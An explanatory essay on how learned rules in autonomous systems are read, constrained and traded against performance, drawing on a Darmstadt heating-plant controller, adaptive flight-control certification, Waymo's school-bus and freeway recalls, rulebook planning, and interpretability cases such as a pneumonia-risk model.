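# Learned rules in adaptive autonomous systems: how to read them, constrain them and trade safety against performance

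## What is a learned rule, and when is a system adaptive?

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person controlling it. Driverless trains have done this for decades. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Docklands Light Railway in London. The railway works well because signals control its traffic and barriers keep people off the tracks, so engineers could write down in advance how the trains should behave. Cars in city streets and robots among factory workers operate in far less predictable surroundings, so engineers increasingly use machine learning for them. In machine learning, an algorithm extracts from data the regularities that link situations to outputs. Each regularity is a learned rule, and the whole set of learned rules that maps what a machine senses to what it does is its policy.

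Learned policies now run outside the laboratory. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had opened its driverless service in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It provided 1,528,823 rides in California alone that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Other applications include drones, power electronics and the tapering of medication (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*).

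### Written and learned rules for one heating plant

A research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt heats its water with two gas-burning units that produce both heat and electricity, a gas boiler, and a heat storage tank. The water should reach 70 °C when the factory is producing and 55 °C when only the building needs heating. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) compares a written controller for this plant with a learned one.

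The written controller works much like a household thermostat. It switches a unit on when the temperature falls below one threshold and off when the temperature rises above a second, higher one. The gap between the two keeps the unit from rapidly switching on and off. An engineer chose these thresholds and can explain why. For continuous adjustments, the controller uses a standard formula that corrects for the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing.

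A learning algorithm can extract rules from data in several forms. The easiest to read is an explicit if-then statement, such as "if the tank is at 66 °C and electricity sells for more than 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, start a gas unit." A decision tree arranges such tests in branches, so that each situation follows one path to one action. Both resemble rules an engineer might write, although a tree learned from data can have thousands of branches.

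A neural network stores its rules differently, as numbers that engineers call weights. An invented network with a single computing unit is enough to show how. Let T be the tank temperature in degrees and p the price of electricity in cents, and let the unit compute

s = 0.5 × (70 − T) + 0.2 × p − 5

A gas unit starts whenever s is above zero. At 66 °C and 10 cents, s is 2 + 2 − 5 = −1, so the gas unit stays off. At 66 °C and 20 cents, s is 2 + 4 − 5 = 1, so it starts. Solving for s = 0 gives the rule that the unit starts above 15 cents at 66 °C and above 5 cents at 62 °C. Nobody wrote this rule down; it follows from 0.5, 0.2 and −5, which the learning algorithm set. A reader can work it out by hand, but the networks that the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes have millions or billions of such numbers, and their rules are only implicit.

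### Where the numbers come from

In supervised learning, the data are examples paired with the right answers. For the heating plant, that could be a log of the sensor readings during an experienced operator's shifts and the setting the operator chose at each moment. The algorithm runs the readings through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the recorded answers (the loss function), adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats. Schoellig and colleagues note that the expert can also be a program that makes good decisions but runs too slowly for use on the machine itself. The loss rarely reaches zero, and the National Academies committee warns that even zero loss does not guarantee correct outputs for inputs that arrive after deployment.

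Reinforcement learning needs no right answers, only a score. At each step the policy receives the current state and issues an action, and the surroundings return a number, the reward. The algorithm searches by trial and error for the policy with the largest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. In a classroom example from Schoellig and colleagues, a cart must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. The reward is high when the pole stands up, the cart is near the middle of its track and the pole turns slowly; it contains no instructions for swinging a pole. During training the program takes some actions at random, because otherwise it might never come across better ones, and performance can get worse for a while before it improves. A designer can write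 a reward that encourages safe behaviour, but standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the finished policy respects any limit at all.

The learned controller at Darmstadt was produced by this second method. Its state included tank temperatures, heat demand and energy prices. Every three minutes it chose one of three settings for each of four devices, giving 81 possible combinations. The reward was a weighted sum of running costs and penalties for problems such as water at the wrong temperature and frequent switching. The controller was trained in simulation, where it learned an odd policy that kept the storage tank permanently in use, alternating between charging and discharging, and never started the second gas unit.

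Over 90 simulated days, the learned policy had lower operating costs than the written rules, at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour against 8.8. In a three-day trial on the real plant, it did worse, with costs of 8.6 cents against 8.3 and water that fell 3.5 degrees short of its target temperature against 1.1. The small difference in cost may mean little because the trial was short and the two runs began from different conditions, but the temperature gap is harder to dismiss.

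Lademann and colleagues suspect several causes, including a discount factor γ that gave the future too little weight. If γ were 0.99 per three-minute step, a reward one day ahead would count for 0.8 per cent of its value, and the benefit of storing heat for the next day's expensive hours would barely affect training.

### A correct program with unknown rules

In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) at the University of York asked how anyone could clear an unmanned aircraft for flight if its controller contained a neural network. They point out that the program that runs a network is ordinary and deterministic, meaning that the same weights and inputs always give the same output. It interprets a set of learnt rules, much as a spreadsheet program interprets formulas. Proving that the program runs correctly doesn't show that the learnt rules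 make sense, just as proving that a spreadsheet multiplies correctly doesn't show that its formulas make sense.

So a manufacturer could develop the network's program to the strictest level of DO-178B, the standard for airborne software at the time, with complete documentation. Inspectors would then know that the software evaluates the weights correctly, but they still wouldn't know what the aircraft would do. Ordinary test statistics are little help, because a single input runs practically the whole program and the share of code tested reaches 100 per cent almost at once.

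Alexander and colleagues call a system adaptive if nobody can predict its behaviour from the initial software design, the current and recent inputs, and the state of the hardware, including any failures. A controller that responds to measured air pressure is not adaptive by this definition, because engineers can predict before take-off what it will do at each pressure. A network that keeps learning in flight is adaptive, because its behaviour also depends on what it has learned since take-off.

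This definition is unclear about networks whose weights engineers froze before delivery. Such a system is adaptive if the design includes only what engineers specified, but not if it also includes the weights, because anyone with a computer could then work out the response to a given input. Alexander and colleagues concede that they cannot find a hard boundary and offer a second definition, under which a system is adaptive if conventional safety arguments about it could be misleading. This clearly covers the frozen network. It seems more useful for safety purposes, because a correct program can contain bad rules whether or not it is still learning.

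### Three regions of behaviour, and why anyone wants adaptation

The York researchers divide an aircraft's behaviour into three regions: normal, abnormal but safe, and unsafe. An aircraft with a failed sensor, for example, may fly abnormally but remain under control. A conventional controller relies on a model of the intact aircraft. If part of a wing breaks away, the same movement of a control surface produces a different motion, and the controller's corrections no longer suit the aircraft. An adaptive controller can adjust to how the damaged aircraft responds and may keep it in the air. That kind of damage then falls in the abnormal but safe region instead of the unsafe one.

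Alexander and colleagues assume that most of the value of adaptation lies in this shift, and that conventional methods could supply the normal behaviour. Some damage is too severe for any controller to handle, but an ideal adaptive controller would keep the aircraft flying up to that limit. They also require that adaptation meant for emergencies add no risk in the two safe regions. They acknowledge that all this is tentative, because no safety cases for adaptive flight control existed to learn from.

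In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, a set of slides from the research institute SRI International, Rushby does not accept wing damage as a reason for adaptive control. Rushby argues that a certifier must know what damage the controller is supposed to handle, and that this is almost impossible to specify usefully. For example, a piece of the wing may come off cleanly, or it may hang on and flap. Advocates of adaptive control often cite two airliner accidents, but Rushby would rather have a better aircraft in those cases. Rushby favours using adaptive control for more modest gains, such as trimming each aircraft individually and reducing the number of separately certified controller settings. There are often as many as 30 of these settings, for different speeds, heights and weights, and adaptive control could replace many of them.

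Present uses support Rushby's view to some extent. The learned controller at Darmstadt was meant to provide cheaper heat on ordinary days. Robotaxis challenge the other York assumption, that conventional methods could supply normal behaviour, because a car must first recognise what is around it and hand-built methods of computer vision performed far worse than learned ones. The National Academies committee reports that deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) cut the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling pictures, from 26 per cent to less than 3. Robotaxis therefore depend on learned rules in the normal region as well, and engineers have no equally capable conventional system to compare them with.

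### Hazards, requirements and safety cases

The basic terms of safety engineering predate machine learning. Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an overheated tank or a car closing on a pedestrian. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. No design eliminates risk, so society has to decide how much to tolerate.

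For each hazard, engineers work out a safety requirement, which is a stated condition that the system must meet to prevent the hazard or make it acceptably unlikely. At Darmstadt, the water in the middle of the buffer tank must stay between 45 and 85 °C during production. A requirement becomes a constraint when it is put in a form that an algorithm can enforce or check. The plant's automation enforces this constraint by restoring the written rules whenever the temperature leaves that range and resuming the learned policy when it returns.

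McDermid and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment. A robot in a care home may need a different safety case from a physically identical robot in a factory because the hazards differ.

The argument usually starts with requirements on the whole vehicle, derives requirements on each part from them, and then gives evidence that each part meets its own. This is harder for learned parts, because a network is trained on examples of a task and nobody states its objectives directly. The data are in effect the specification, and the National Academies committee points out that this specification will always be incomplete, because no one can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan. Robotaxis have driven past stopped school buses, which shows that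 makers can know a requirement and still not have it in the learned rules.

### Learning that stops and learning that continues

How much of the evidence engineers can gather in advance depends on when the learning ends. Offline adaptation ends before deployment, while online adaptation continues as the system operates. The US Federal Aviation Administration makes the same distinction between "learned" and "learning" AI. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* avoids the words "offline" and "online" because readers might think of an internet connection.

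With offline adaptation, engineers can examine the finished policy before anyone depends on it. But the policy covers only the situations they anticipated in training and whatever the network interpolates between them. In one race described by the National Academies committee, a drone with a learned policy beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second. After a slight change to the course, human champions won easily. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in a robot that operates a video-game controller. Even small differences between learning and deployment conditions could significantly degrade its policies.

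Online adaptation should cope better with the damage that actually happens, rather than the damage someone imagined during training. Alexander and colleagues agree, but call this a hypothesis. The drawback is that nobody fully knows the system's behaviour before operation. Continued learning can also weaken the safety that a system had on delivery, as the FAA warns in a passage quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

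### Reading, constraining, trading off

Anyone responsible for a learned policy has three tasks that interfere with each other: finding out what its rules are, keeping them within the safety requirements, and deciding how much performance to give up in the process.

An engineer who finds a bad line in the written heating program can change that line, but a network has no such line, and changing one weight can alter its output in many situations. According to the National Academies committee, nobody can yet inspect the inside of a large network for gaps and errors. Designers therefore have to limit the network's behaviour from outside, and because they can't see which rules are bad, their limits have to be broad enough to block some good actions along with the dangerous ones.

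Constraining a learned policy can reduce its performance. The engineers at Darmstadt allowed only a few fixed settings per device and barred the policy from stopping a gas unit within three hours of starting it. Both measures made the plant steadier, but Lademann and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed settings also reduced the scope for optimisation, which was the reason for using a learned policy. A designer who wants to recover the lost performance may loosen the limits or train a bigger network, which has more weights to read. Even choosing which limit to loosen is hard. Lademann and colleagues trace the plant's odd behaviour to missing forecasts, the weighting of the reward and the discount factor, which are all features of the training set-up and which they describe as coupled.

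## How can a system break a safety rule its makers already knew?

Before a known hazard can affect what a network learns, engineers have to turn the requirements on the vehicle and its components into numbers that a test can check, and then into data. Some of the original meaning can be lost at each step. Even if every component meets its own requirement, the vehicle may still break the overall requirement from which those were derived, because a change in one component can alter the effect of another.

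### From a hazard to a number

A team at the University of York has laid out this translation as a six-stage procedure called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply it to a camera system that reads road signs. Engineers first describe the component's role, its surroundings and the hazards it could contribute to. They then translate the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the network, and these into requirements on the data. After training the network, they test it on inputs that were not in the training data. Finally, they install it and check that the vehicle still meets its original requirements. Each stage adds evidence to the safety case, and engineers may have to return to any earlier stage after a bad result. The procedure deals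 mainly with offline supervised learning.

The description at the start matters because similar mistakes can have different consequences. A car may enter a junction at speed if the network misses a stop sign, but if the network reads a sign correctly and puts it in the wrong place, the car may obey a sign meant for the exit lane and stop abruptly on a motorway. A test that only counts correctly read signs would miss the second problem.

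AMLAS leaves engineers to work out the requirements themselves. Neither it nor its companion procedure for whole systems explains in detail how to write a clear requirement for a learned component, or how to show that it follows from the requirement above it. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveyed the literature and found this to be a significant gap.

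Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, try to fill the gap for one function, automated lane centering on a US highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 metres per second (about 70 mph) in a lane 3.7 metres wide. A network finds the lane markings in camera images. A tracker uses the markings to estimate the car's distance from the middle of the lane, and a controller steers accordingly. The hazard is an unintended lane departure or a collision.

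| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Never misjudge the sideways position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 camera frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; never extrapolate from old markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Lane-detection component | Ignore marks shorter than 30 cm, such as debris or worn paint; go fewer than 94 frames in a row without detecting a marking |
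| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, average squared position error below 0.66 |

A centred car has 0.95 metres of room on each side, so an error of 0.66 metres still leaves a margin. The 94 frames correspond to 0.94 seconds, which implies that the camera takes 100 frames a second. The perception system may therefore exceed the error limit for at most 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

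In the last row, accuracy is the share of all the network's decisions that are correct. Recall is the share of real markings it finds, and precision is the share of its reported markings that are real. The network may miss up to 9 per cent of real markings, but no more than one in 200 of its reported markings may be false.

### What the averages leave out

The perception requirement limits how long an error may last, while the accuracy requirement limits only the number of errors. For example, on a test set of 10,000 frames, a network that gets 1,110 wrong would meet the accuracy requirement whether those errors were scattered or consecutive.

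Consecutive frames show nearly the same road in the same light, so whatever causes an error in one frame is likely to cause one in the next. If errors were independent between frames, the chance that 143 given frames in a row would all be wrong would be less than 10⁻¹³⁶, and runs of errors could be ignored.

Shahbeigi and colleagues hold that a failure that a particular input always triggers is unacceptable, however low its probability. Developers have to remove such failures before release. If they find one during validation, their earlier assumptions no longer hold and they have to restart the safety process.

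For errors that are only partly correlated, they assume that the failure rate grows from frame to frame by a factor of 1.05. This gives a maximum failure rate of 0.027 per frame, or a minimum accuracy of 0.973. They then accept an accuracy of 0.889, citing other safeguards in the car's design and the results of offline validation. The lower figure allows about four times as many errors. It may be adequate, but a threshold that depends on validation results partly reflects how well the existing network performs.

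The calculation is hard to reproduce. A failure rate that started at 0.027 and grew by 5 per cent per frame would rise about a thousandfold over 143 frames, to far above 1. Shahbeigi and colleagues say the final value is at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and leave the full derivation to later work.

The position error has a simpler problem. Engineers took the perception limit of 0.66 metres and required the network's average *squared* error to stay below 0.66. The square root of 0.66 is 0.81, so a network that is typically off by 0.81 metres could pass. An average also permits a few much larger errors if the rest are small.

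Translating requirements into data raises a different difficulty, because the data have to convey what the words in a requirement mean. Shahbeigi and Hawkins give the example of "pedestrian", which nobody can define completely. The network therefore learns a definition from images labelled by people, who do not apply the word consistently. In one cited experiment, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81 per cent of their second labels matched their first. A structured labelling tool improved consistency. The survey recommends specifying what can be specified and relying on monitoring during operation for the rest.

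The data must also cover the whole operating domain. The lane-centering study divides this domain into smaller ones, starting with a sunny highway and then adding rain and other conditions that affect the network. Engineers attach the numerical requirements to each of these conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave it to future work to determine what the training data must contain to satisfy these requirements.

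### The stopped school buses

A stopped US school bus is much easier to define than a pedestrian. It has flashing red lights and a stop sign that swings out from its side, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while it displays these signals.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right-hand side of a school bus that was letting students off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to the students, and went down the road past the extended stop arm on the other side. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already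 happened.

Waymo explained the problem in December in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. The driving software had a feature that kept cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had not caused the problem until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released a new version of the software that changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes classified itself as an obstruction and drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

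Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. All 3,067 affected vehicles received it between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It decided on a formal recall on 2 December, when every affected vehicle already had the correction.

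The case shows that cars which usually meet a requirement can stop meeting it after a change elsewhere in the software. It does not prove that a learned rule overrode a written one, because the filing does not state how much of the priority logic engineers wrote by hand and how much came from training.

### An unchanged rule with a new effect

In an invented example, the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, compares the penalties for two options. Waiting has a penalty of 10 × p, where p is the predicted probability that the bus is about to move, because the car may be in its way. Driving on has a penalty of 6 because it means passing a stop arm.

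With the old predictions, p is 0.3 for a bus that is loading children. Waiting costs 3 and driving on costs 6, so the car waits. With the new predictions, p is 0.8 for the same bus. Waiting now costs 8, so the car drives on, even though the 10 and the 6 have not changed. The fault was already there, since the car would have passed the bus at any p above 0.6, but the old predictions never went that high.

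Waymo has not published how its planner weighs requirements, and the real system is certainly more complicated than this example. But the example fits the company's account and shows how ordinary testing could miss such a fault. A test of the priority feature alone would give the same results before and after August. A test of the new predictions might even show an improvement, because the predictions could be better for traffic overall but worse for stopped buses. Only a test of the complete car in front of a loading school bus would reveal the problem. AMLAS puts such tests in its last stage, but a company that updates its software often must decide which to repeat after each change.

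It was sensible to require that a car stop for a school bus and that it not block a bus trying to pull out. The two requirements conflicted only because a prediction was wrong. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a school bus does not move until it has closed its door and turned off its signals, so a waiting car does not delay it.

### Incidents after the fix

Koopman, who has worked on the safety of autonomous vehicles for about 30 years, doubts that Waymo's explanation is complete. Waymo described cars that yielded and then moved off too early, but many of the videos show cars that never visibly slowed down. Koopman speculates that the problem came with a move to end-to-end learning, in which one network handles most of the path from sensors to driving commands. No public evidence supports this speculation. His objection about the videos is stronger, because it suggests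 at least one further cause.

The incidents also continued. On 24 November 2025, a week after the last car had received the correction, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the official asked whether the company would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo declined, according to a police chief whom Koopman quotes. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Austin had counted 23 incidents by late January, some of them after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

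A later case had a different immediate cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly answered "No", and because of that answer the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, but its account does not mention the priority feature.

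In December, NHTSA had asked for the criteria by which the software or a remote agent could let a car proceed past a stopped bus, and for a brief explanation of the decision-making behind each potential violation (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). If a network made the decision, engineers may have to reconstruct that explanation.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. Most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo completed the fix on 17 November 2025. The agency is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and has not found that the fix failed. Comparing the number of incidents before and after the fix is not enough to show whether it worked, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the period afterwards was longer. Waymo said in The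 Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, though schools were closed for part of that time.

Waymo has also compared its cars with human drivers, who illegally pass school buses too. Austin has issued more than 7,000 violations to drivers, compared with 24 to Waymo at the time of Koopman's article. Koopman replies that Waymo had only about 200 cars in the city, and that about 98 per cent of the drivers who received a violation did not receive a second. The comparison per car is rough, because a robotaxi spends far more of the day on the road than a private car. But the repeat rate reflects a real difference, because a driver may learn from a fine, while all of Waymo's cars run the same software and will keep making the same mistake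 until engineers correct it.

Koopman proposed placing stopped school buses outside the operating domain until Waymo could show that its cars handled them. The cars would avoid school routes at the relevant hours, or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading. The proposal resembles the York rule that a reproducible failure restarts the safety process, and Waymo would have lost some rides under it.

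A separate NHTSA investigation concerns a requirement that is harder to state. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model predicts an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Blad reports that the agency is examining how the car is meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether it keeps to the speed limit. A car within the limit can still be going faster than a careful driver would with children nearby, and no sign shows that lower speed.

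### Floodwater and road works

Waymo's 2026 recalls involved different failures. On 20 April 2026, an empty car approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but it only slowed down and kept going. Its response was too weak, even though its perception had worked. The filing doesn't mention a competing requirement, but one may have been to avoid the danger of stopping on a fast road, since the defect occurred only on higher-speed roads.

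The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places where a fast road might flood. This made the operating domain smaller but did not change how the cars reacted to water. The company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

The freeway recall is closer to the school-bus case. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", to a failure to notice the road works, or to both. The first fault means that the software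 recognises the construction zone but gives it too little weight. If the software does not recognise the zone at all, that weight makes no difference.

Unlike the bus defect, which Waymo had traced to a recent update, this one affected software going back to March 2022. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways only in November 2025, which probably exposed weaknesses that had seldom shown up on city streets. To fix both faults, Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June.

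In early November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all of the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo replied that the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

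In both the school-bus and freeway cases, similar incidents happened after Waymo adjusted the priorities. The causes of the later incidents are not public and may have little to do with priorities.

### Ranking the rules

If a new prediction can change the decision when requirements are weighed against each other, an alternative is to rank them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), and used it on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. They define a rule as a measure of violation that gives each possible course of events a number, which is zero if the car complies and rises as the violation gets worse. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority.

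The priority order need not rank every pair of rules. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines a rulebook as a pair ⟨R, ≤⟩, where R is a finite set of rules and r₁ ≤ r₂ means that r₂ has at least the priority of r₁. The relation is a preorder, so if r₁ ≤ r₂ and r₂ ≤ r₃, then r₁ ≤ r₃. One rule may rank above another, two rules may be equivalent, or the designer may leave them incomparable. In an example with six rules, r₁ and r₂ are incomparable and both rank above r₃ and r₄, which are equivalent to each other. The rule r₅ is incomparable with r₃ and r₄, and r₆ ranks below all the others.

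The planner then compares possible trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranking rule that y violates more than x does. In the invented bus example, suppose that "remain stopped for a school bus" ranks above "do not impede priority vehicles". Waiting violates the lower rule by 10 × p, while driving on violates the higher one. Waiting is therefore better whether p is 0.3, 0.8 or 1, so a bad prediction can no longer make the car drive past the bus.

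By Waymo's description, the corrected software no longer ranks clearing the way for other vehicles above staying stopped for a school bus, which amounts to the same ordering. A company that had written down this ranking beforehand could have checked each new release against it. This is the best argument for rulebooks, and it holds even if the planner doesn't use one.

However, ranking a rule higher does not help if the system's inputs are wrong. On 12 January the remote agent told the car that there was no school bus with active signals. Given that answer, neither waiting nor driving on violates the school-bus rule, so the car follows lower-ranked rules and drives on. The same thing happens when the software fails to recognise a construction zone.

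Strict ranking can also produce absurd results, because even a large violation of a lower rule can't outweigh a tiny violation of a higher one. Suppose that "stay a metre away from parked cars" ranks above "reach the destination", and the car has room to pass a parked delivery van at a distance of only 95 centimetres. If waiting is the only alternative, the car will wait until the van leaves. Stopping too readily also causes problems in traffic. The designer can count 95 centimetres as compliance, but must then choose how much tolerance to allow, which is much like setting weights.

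The right order of priority may also depend on the situation. Waymo's freeway remedy gave construction zones more priority over other hazards. That is right if the other hazard is a slow car ahead, but if a truck is about to hit the Waymo from behind and the coned-off lane is empty, swerving into that lane may be safest. A rulebook can handle this by ranking collisions with people first, other collisions second and lane closures third. To apply that ranking, though, the planner again has to predict, possibly with a learned model, whether the truck will hit the Waymo and whether anyone is working behind the cones.

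Designers can leave rules unranked when they find them hard to compare. But if r₁ and r₂ are incomparable, and one trajectory violates r₁ more while the other violates r₂ more, the rulebook does not rank either trajectory above the other. Another part of the software must then choose between them, perhaps by a rule that nobody wrote down.

A planner can apply a rulebook directly only if it generates candidate trajectories and compares them. A network that turns camera images straight into steering and braking commands has no such step. Its designers would have to build the rulebook's ranking into training, or add a safety monitor that checks each command before the car carries it out.

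## Why are learned rules hard to read?

A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may still contain something like a rule about school buses. If engineers could read that rule, they could compare it with the law before the car drove on a public road. Four obstacles make it hard to read, and removing one does little to reduce the others.

### One rule, many weights

An invented network with two inputs shows the problem on a small scale. Let b be 1 if there is a stopped school bus ahead and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if there are traffic cones ahead and 0 otherwise. The network computes two intermediate values

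h₁ = b + c

h₂ = b − c

and then two outputs

stop = h₁ + h₂

change lane = h₁ − h₂

The car carries out an action if that action's output is above 0.5, and more sharply at higher values. For a bus alone, h₁ and h₂ are both 1, so "stop" is 2 and "change lane" is 0. For cones alone, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is −1, so "stop" is 0 and "change lane" is 2. The network follows two sensible rules, but each uses both intermediate values, so neither has its own separate part of the network.

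Suppose an engineer wants gentler lane changes at cones and raises the weight of c in h₂ from −1 to 0. "Change lane" falls from 2 to 1, as intended. But "stop" rises from 0 to 1, so the car now tries to stop and change lanes at the same time.

Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, has about 10 billion weights, compared with eight in the invented network. Researchers call the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour a circuit, and they usually assume that each of its smallest pieces performs only one operation. Even the invented network violates this assumption. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) adds that different methods of analysis can produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

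### Features without names

A rule can also be unreadable because it depends on a feature of the data that people have no concept for. Training favours any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it corresponds to something people recognise, such as a pedestrian or a lane.

The driving model ORION shows how odd such features can be. It writes a description of the scene and a driving instruction before it plans a path. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran ORION on an empty simulated street and replaced this text with text it had produced while braking, leaving all other inputs unchanged. The new text shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds at 82 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average.

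When the researchers shuffled the words of the text at random, the effect was almost the same, at 0.43 metres, which suggests that the model was responding to something other than the text's meaning. When they inserted only the word "depicts", repeated many times, the effect nearly doubled to 0.85 metres. That word appeared in all of ORION's descriptions on that route. A text written to make the car accelerate made it brake. An engineer who extracted this rule would learn that the car slows down for "depicts", which corresponds to no hazard on the road.

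### A readable rule that misleads

A rule can be short, use familiar concepts and still be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a mid-1990s project that used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

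Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. On one set of patients, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up one weighted term per feature. On another set, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher.

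The project also tested an algorithm that learned explicit if-then rules. One of these rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping these patients alive.

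The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients. But they worried that the network might contain other such rules that nobody could see. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment. They therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

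Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second data set, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model adds up values from 46 graphs, one per feature, and 10 more for pairs of features, so a doctor can look at the asthma graph and redraw it. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and similar ones for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They also showed a lower risk for patients with no blood urea measurement, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

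In a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said that the 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those patterns at the time. The caution about the network was justified, but the readable rules were incomplete. Recognising the asthma rule as a mistake also required knowing how hospitals treat asthma, which was not in the data.

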